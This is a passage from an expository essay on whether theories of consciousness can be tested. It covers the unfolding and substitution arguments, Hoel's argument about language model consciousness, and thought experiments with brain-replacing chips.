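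| Step | Flash? | Output of the unit with the loop | Output of the row without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Off | Off (from A) |
| 2 | Yes | On | On (from B) |
| 3 | No | On | On (from C) |
| 4 | No | On | On (from D) |

Four steps allow 16 different sequences of flashes, and the two networks give the same outputs for all of them. *Time consciousness* describes this move, known as unfolding, as adding layers in space. The row works for only four steps, whereas the single unit could continue indefinitely. Matching it for a thousand steps would require a thousand units.

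Recurrent processing theory requires feedback for experience. Integrated information theory gives a value of zero to any network without it. Neither theory says that a flash detector has much of a mind, but Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, apply the same reasoning to networks large enough to talk about what they see:

1. Scientists infer experience from physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
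2. For any network with feedback, there could be one without it that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the other way round.
3. No experiment that relies on outputs can tell the two apart.
4. Researchers can't use brain activity as an independent sign of experience, because how it relates to experience is what they want to find out.

They conclude that a theory based on the pattern of connections is false if its supporters accept that the unfolded network is conscious, and that no experiment can support the theory if they deny it.

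Doerig and colleagues also describe an implant that replaces the brain's sound-processing areas with an unfolded equivalent. It receives and sends the same spikes as the old tissue, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. Conversely, engineers could add a device that scrambles a network's signals using a great deal of feedback, followed by another that unscrambles them. The network would behave the same, but its integrated information could be as high as they liked. With a suitable device, the network could say that it saw a cat when, according to the theory, it was smelling ham.

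Unfolding a whole brain would take an enormous number of parts, but the argument doesn't need the extra parts. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) constructs a system without feedback that is no larger than the original and goes through a matching series of internal states. The theory still assigns integrated information to the original and none to the system without feedback, so its result depends on how a system physically encodes its states.

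### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem to almost any theory. Let o be all the data from one experiment. Researchers use part of it, the reports, to infer what the subject experienced, which we can write as inf(o). They use another part, such as a brain scan, to work out which experiences the theory allows, which we can write as pred(o). The result counts against the theory if the inferred experience is not among the allowed ones:

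inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

If we treat switching on as a report, the two flash detectors give identical reports, so researchers must infer the same thing about both. But a theory that says experience requires feedback predicts some experience for the unit with the loop and none for the row. The theory is therefore wrong about the row if researchers infer an experience, and about the unit with the loop if they infer none.

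The argument needs only a theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions and systems whose insides can vary while their reports stay the same, so it doesn't depend on loops. Kleiner and Hoel prove that under those conditions, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. A supporter could avoid this result by tying the theory's predictions so closely to reports that the two can never differ. The theory that whatever acts conscious is conscious does this, and no observation could count against it.

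Researchers dispute whether functionalist theories escape this problem. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, offers a proof that a very broad class of them does, because no suitable substitutions exist for them. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, replies by replacing a program with the shortest one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which always exists. A theory that treats the two programs differently faces the same mismatch as before, while for a theory that treats all such programs alike, only inputs and outputs matter.

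Hoel thinks theories based on continual learning can avoid both outcomes, because a fixed network can't substitute for one that keeps changing. Hoel also argues that today's language models are not conscious, because they don't learn continually. But a critic could treat everything that happens to a learner over its whole life as one very long input. A large enough row of units could then unfold the learning, just as four units unfolded the memory.

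In Kleiner and Hoel's theorem, the row of units shows that the theory is false only if the row's reports are as trustworthy as those of the unit with the loop. Someone who thinks that feedback is necessary for experience will not accept that, and would say that the inference from reports has failed. The argument does clearly show that reports alone can't confirm a theory that treats two systems differently when their reports are the same.

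### Whether a Type A view can be tested

Klatzmann and Doerig apply this reasoning to Type A views, which hold that living tissue matters to consciousness even where it makes no difference to the processing. If surgeons replaced a crucial part of a patient's brain with a chip that did the same processing, the patient would give the same answers in every experiment. A Type A view implies that the patient's experience would have changed or disappeared, and that nobody could collect any evidence of this.

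Klatzmann and Doerig think real patients are already coming close to this case. The woman with 96 electrodes said she saw spots of light, and researchers believed her. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, someone with a Type A view must always wonder whether such a patient reports the spots without experiencing them, because the implant isn't biological.

The example is weaker than they suggest. Her electrodes stimulated living neurons in her visual cortex, and a supporter of a Type A view can hold that those neurons produced the experience. Only someone who thought the eye had to take part would have reason to doubt her report, and that view is unlikely to be right, since people see things in dreams with their eyes closed. Their argument does apply to the chip, and to the surgeon's artificial piece of cortex if it copies all the processing.

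On a Type B view, no such chip is possible, so anyone who built one would refute the view.

### Extending a law beyond the people who confirmed it

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that the unfolding argument rules out too much. If many different networks can produce the same behaviour, so can many different programs. A program that doubles a number could first add 7 and then subtract 7 before doubling, and its answers would be the same. More seriously, an enormous table of ready-made replies could match the behaviour of a person who thinks before speaking. Most functionalists believe that the table has no mind, and their reason concerns what happens inside it. By the standards of the unfolding argument, that makes their view unscientific too.

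Supporters of the unfolding argument have answered a similar objection by saying that the table would also contain a global workspace, if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues reply that the table and the workspace produce the same behaviour in different ways, so a theory that doesn't distinguish them is about behaviour and not about the mind. This seems right, and it means functionalists who think the steps of processing matter can't use the unfolding argument against their opponents without weakening their own position.

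Usher and colleagues would instead restrict which systems researchers use to test theories. They take a report as good evidence when nobody has reason to suspect a lie, the route from experience to speech is undamaged, and the speaker is like us in relevant ways. Healthy people meet these conditions, so researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in one visual area in volunteers, or in themselves, and find out whether the person loses part of what they see. An unfolded robot isn't like us in the relevant ways, so its reports could not refute the result.

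A theory that passed enough tests of this kind might apply to other systems. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds that, to the extent that evidence from human brains supports the theory, people can use it to judge whether animals and computers are conscious. Similarly, nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens to an object after it falls in, but physicists trust general relativity's account of the first moments because the theory has passed many tests elsewhere.

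Suppose another theory agreed with general relativity everywhere outside black holes but disagreed about the inside. Observations from outside would support both theories equally, so physicists would have to choose by simplicity or by fit with the rest of physics. Similarly, a pulse that disrupts feedback in someone's visual cortex also disrupts whatever the feedback was doing, so a loss of sight would equally support a law about feedback and a law about that function. Usher and colleagues accept that such an experiment would show only what human consciousness requires. They suggest that scientists might for now say nothing about very different systems, or might extend their theories by analogy and later test the analogy by implanting artificial structures in human brains. That test would have the same problem as the surgeon's device, because the patient would report whatever the implant's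 signals allowed.

A view can also be true even if nobody could ever test it. A particular dinosaur had either an odd or an even number of scales on its back when it died, although no evidence of which remains. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a Type A view could be true in principle and call it "scientifically inert". Being untestable is a good reason not to expect experiments to support the view, but it doesn't make the view less likely to be true. There could still be other reasons for or against it, such as how simple the resulting laws would be.

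### Reading the results

Suppose that the surgeon's patient wakes up, sorts the tomatoes correctly and says that they all look grey. The patient's words come from the living part of the brain, so the device must have affected that part differently. The chip may pass on enough information for sorting but leave out a signal that other areas need. The result would therefore not yet show that silicon can't support the experience of colour.

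Engineers could look for the missing signal by comparing the chip's output with recordings made from the old tissue. If the two differ, they can correct the chip and ask the patient again. If the spikes match and tomatoes still look grey to the patient, the tissue may also have been affecting nearby cells in another way, such as by releasing nitric oxide or producing an electric field. A chip that did this as well might bring the colours back. If the chip reproduced every physical effect the tissue had on its surroundings and the patient still reported grey, known physics could not explain the report.

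| Report after the operation | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Colours are missing, and a better chip restores them | The better chip performs a function that the earlier one lacked | Whether the chip itself supports any experience |
| Colours are missing with every chip that anyone can build | A Type B view about some function of living tissue | Whether a different material could do the job |
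| Nothing has changed | The chip does everything that the report depends on | Whether experience also needs living tissue, as on a Type A view |
| The tomato appears in the artificial hemisphere's half of the scene | The machine can supply what the living half needs to report it | Which side the experience arises in |

Negative results from an artificial hemisphere would be harder to interpret. If the subject saw nothing on the machine's side, the machine might lack experience, but the cut fibres might also have failed to grow onto the sheet. Researchers could first test the sheet by using it to reconnect two living hemispheres in an animal. If the animal could again match pictures across its visual field, they would know the connection worked.

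The most useful experiment would probably compare several chips in the same patient. One might copy only the average firing rate of the old neurons, another the exact timing of each spike, and a third both the timing and the neurons' response to nitric oxide. The surgeon could switch between them without telling the patient which was active. If the patient reported that colours disappeared with the chip that copied only firing rates and came back with the chip that copied timing, then the reports would depend on spike timing. If adding the response to nitric oxide made no further difference, the simplest law that fitted the reports would include spike timing and leave out nitric oxide. Someone with a strict Type A view could accept all these results and still hold that the patient had not seen red since the operation.
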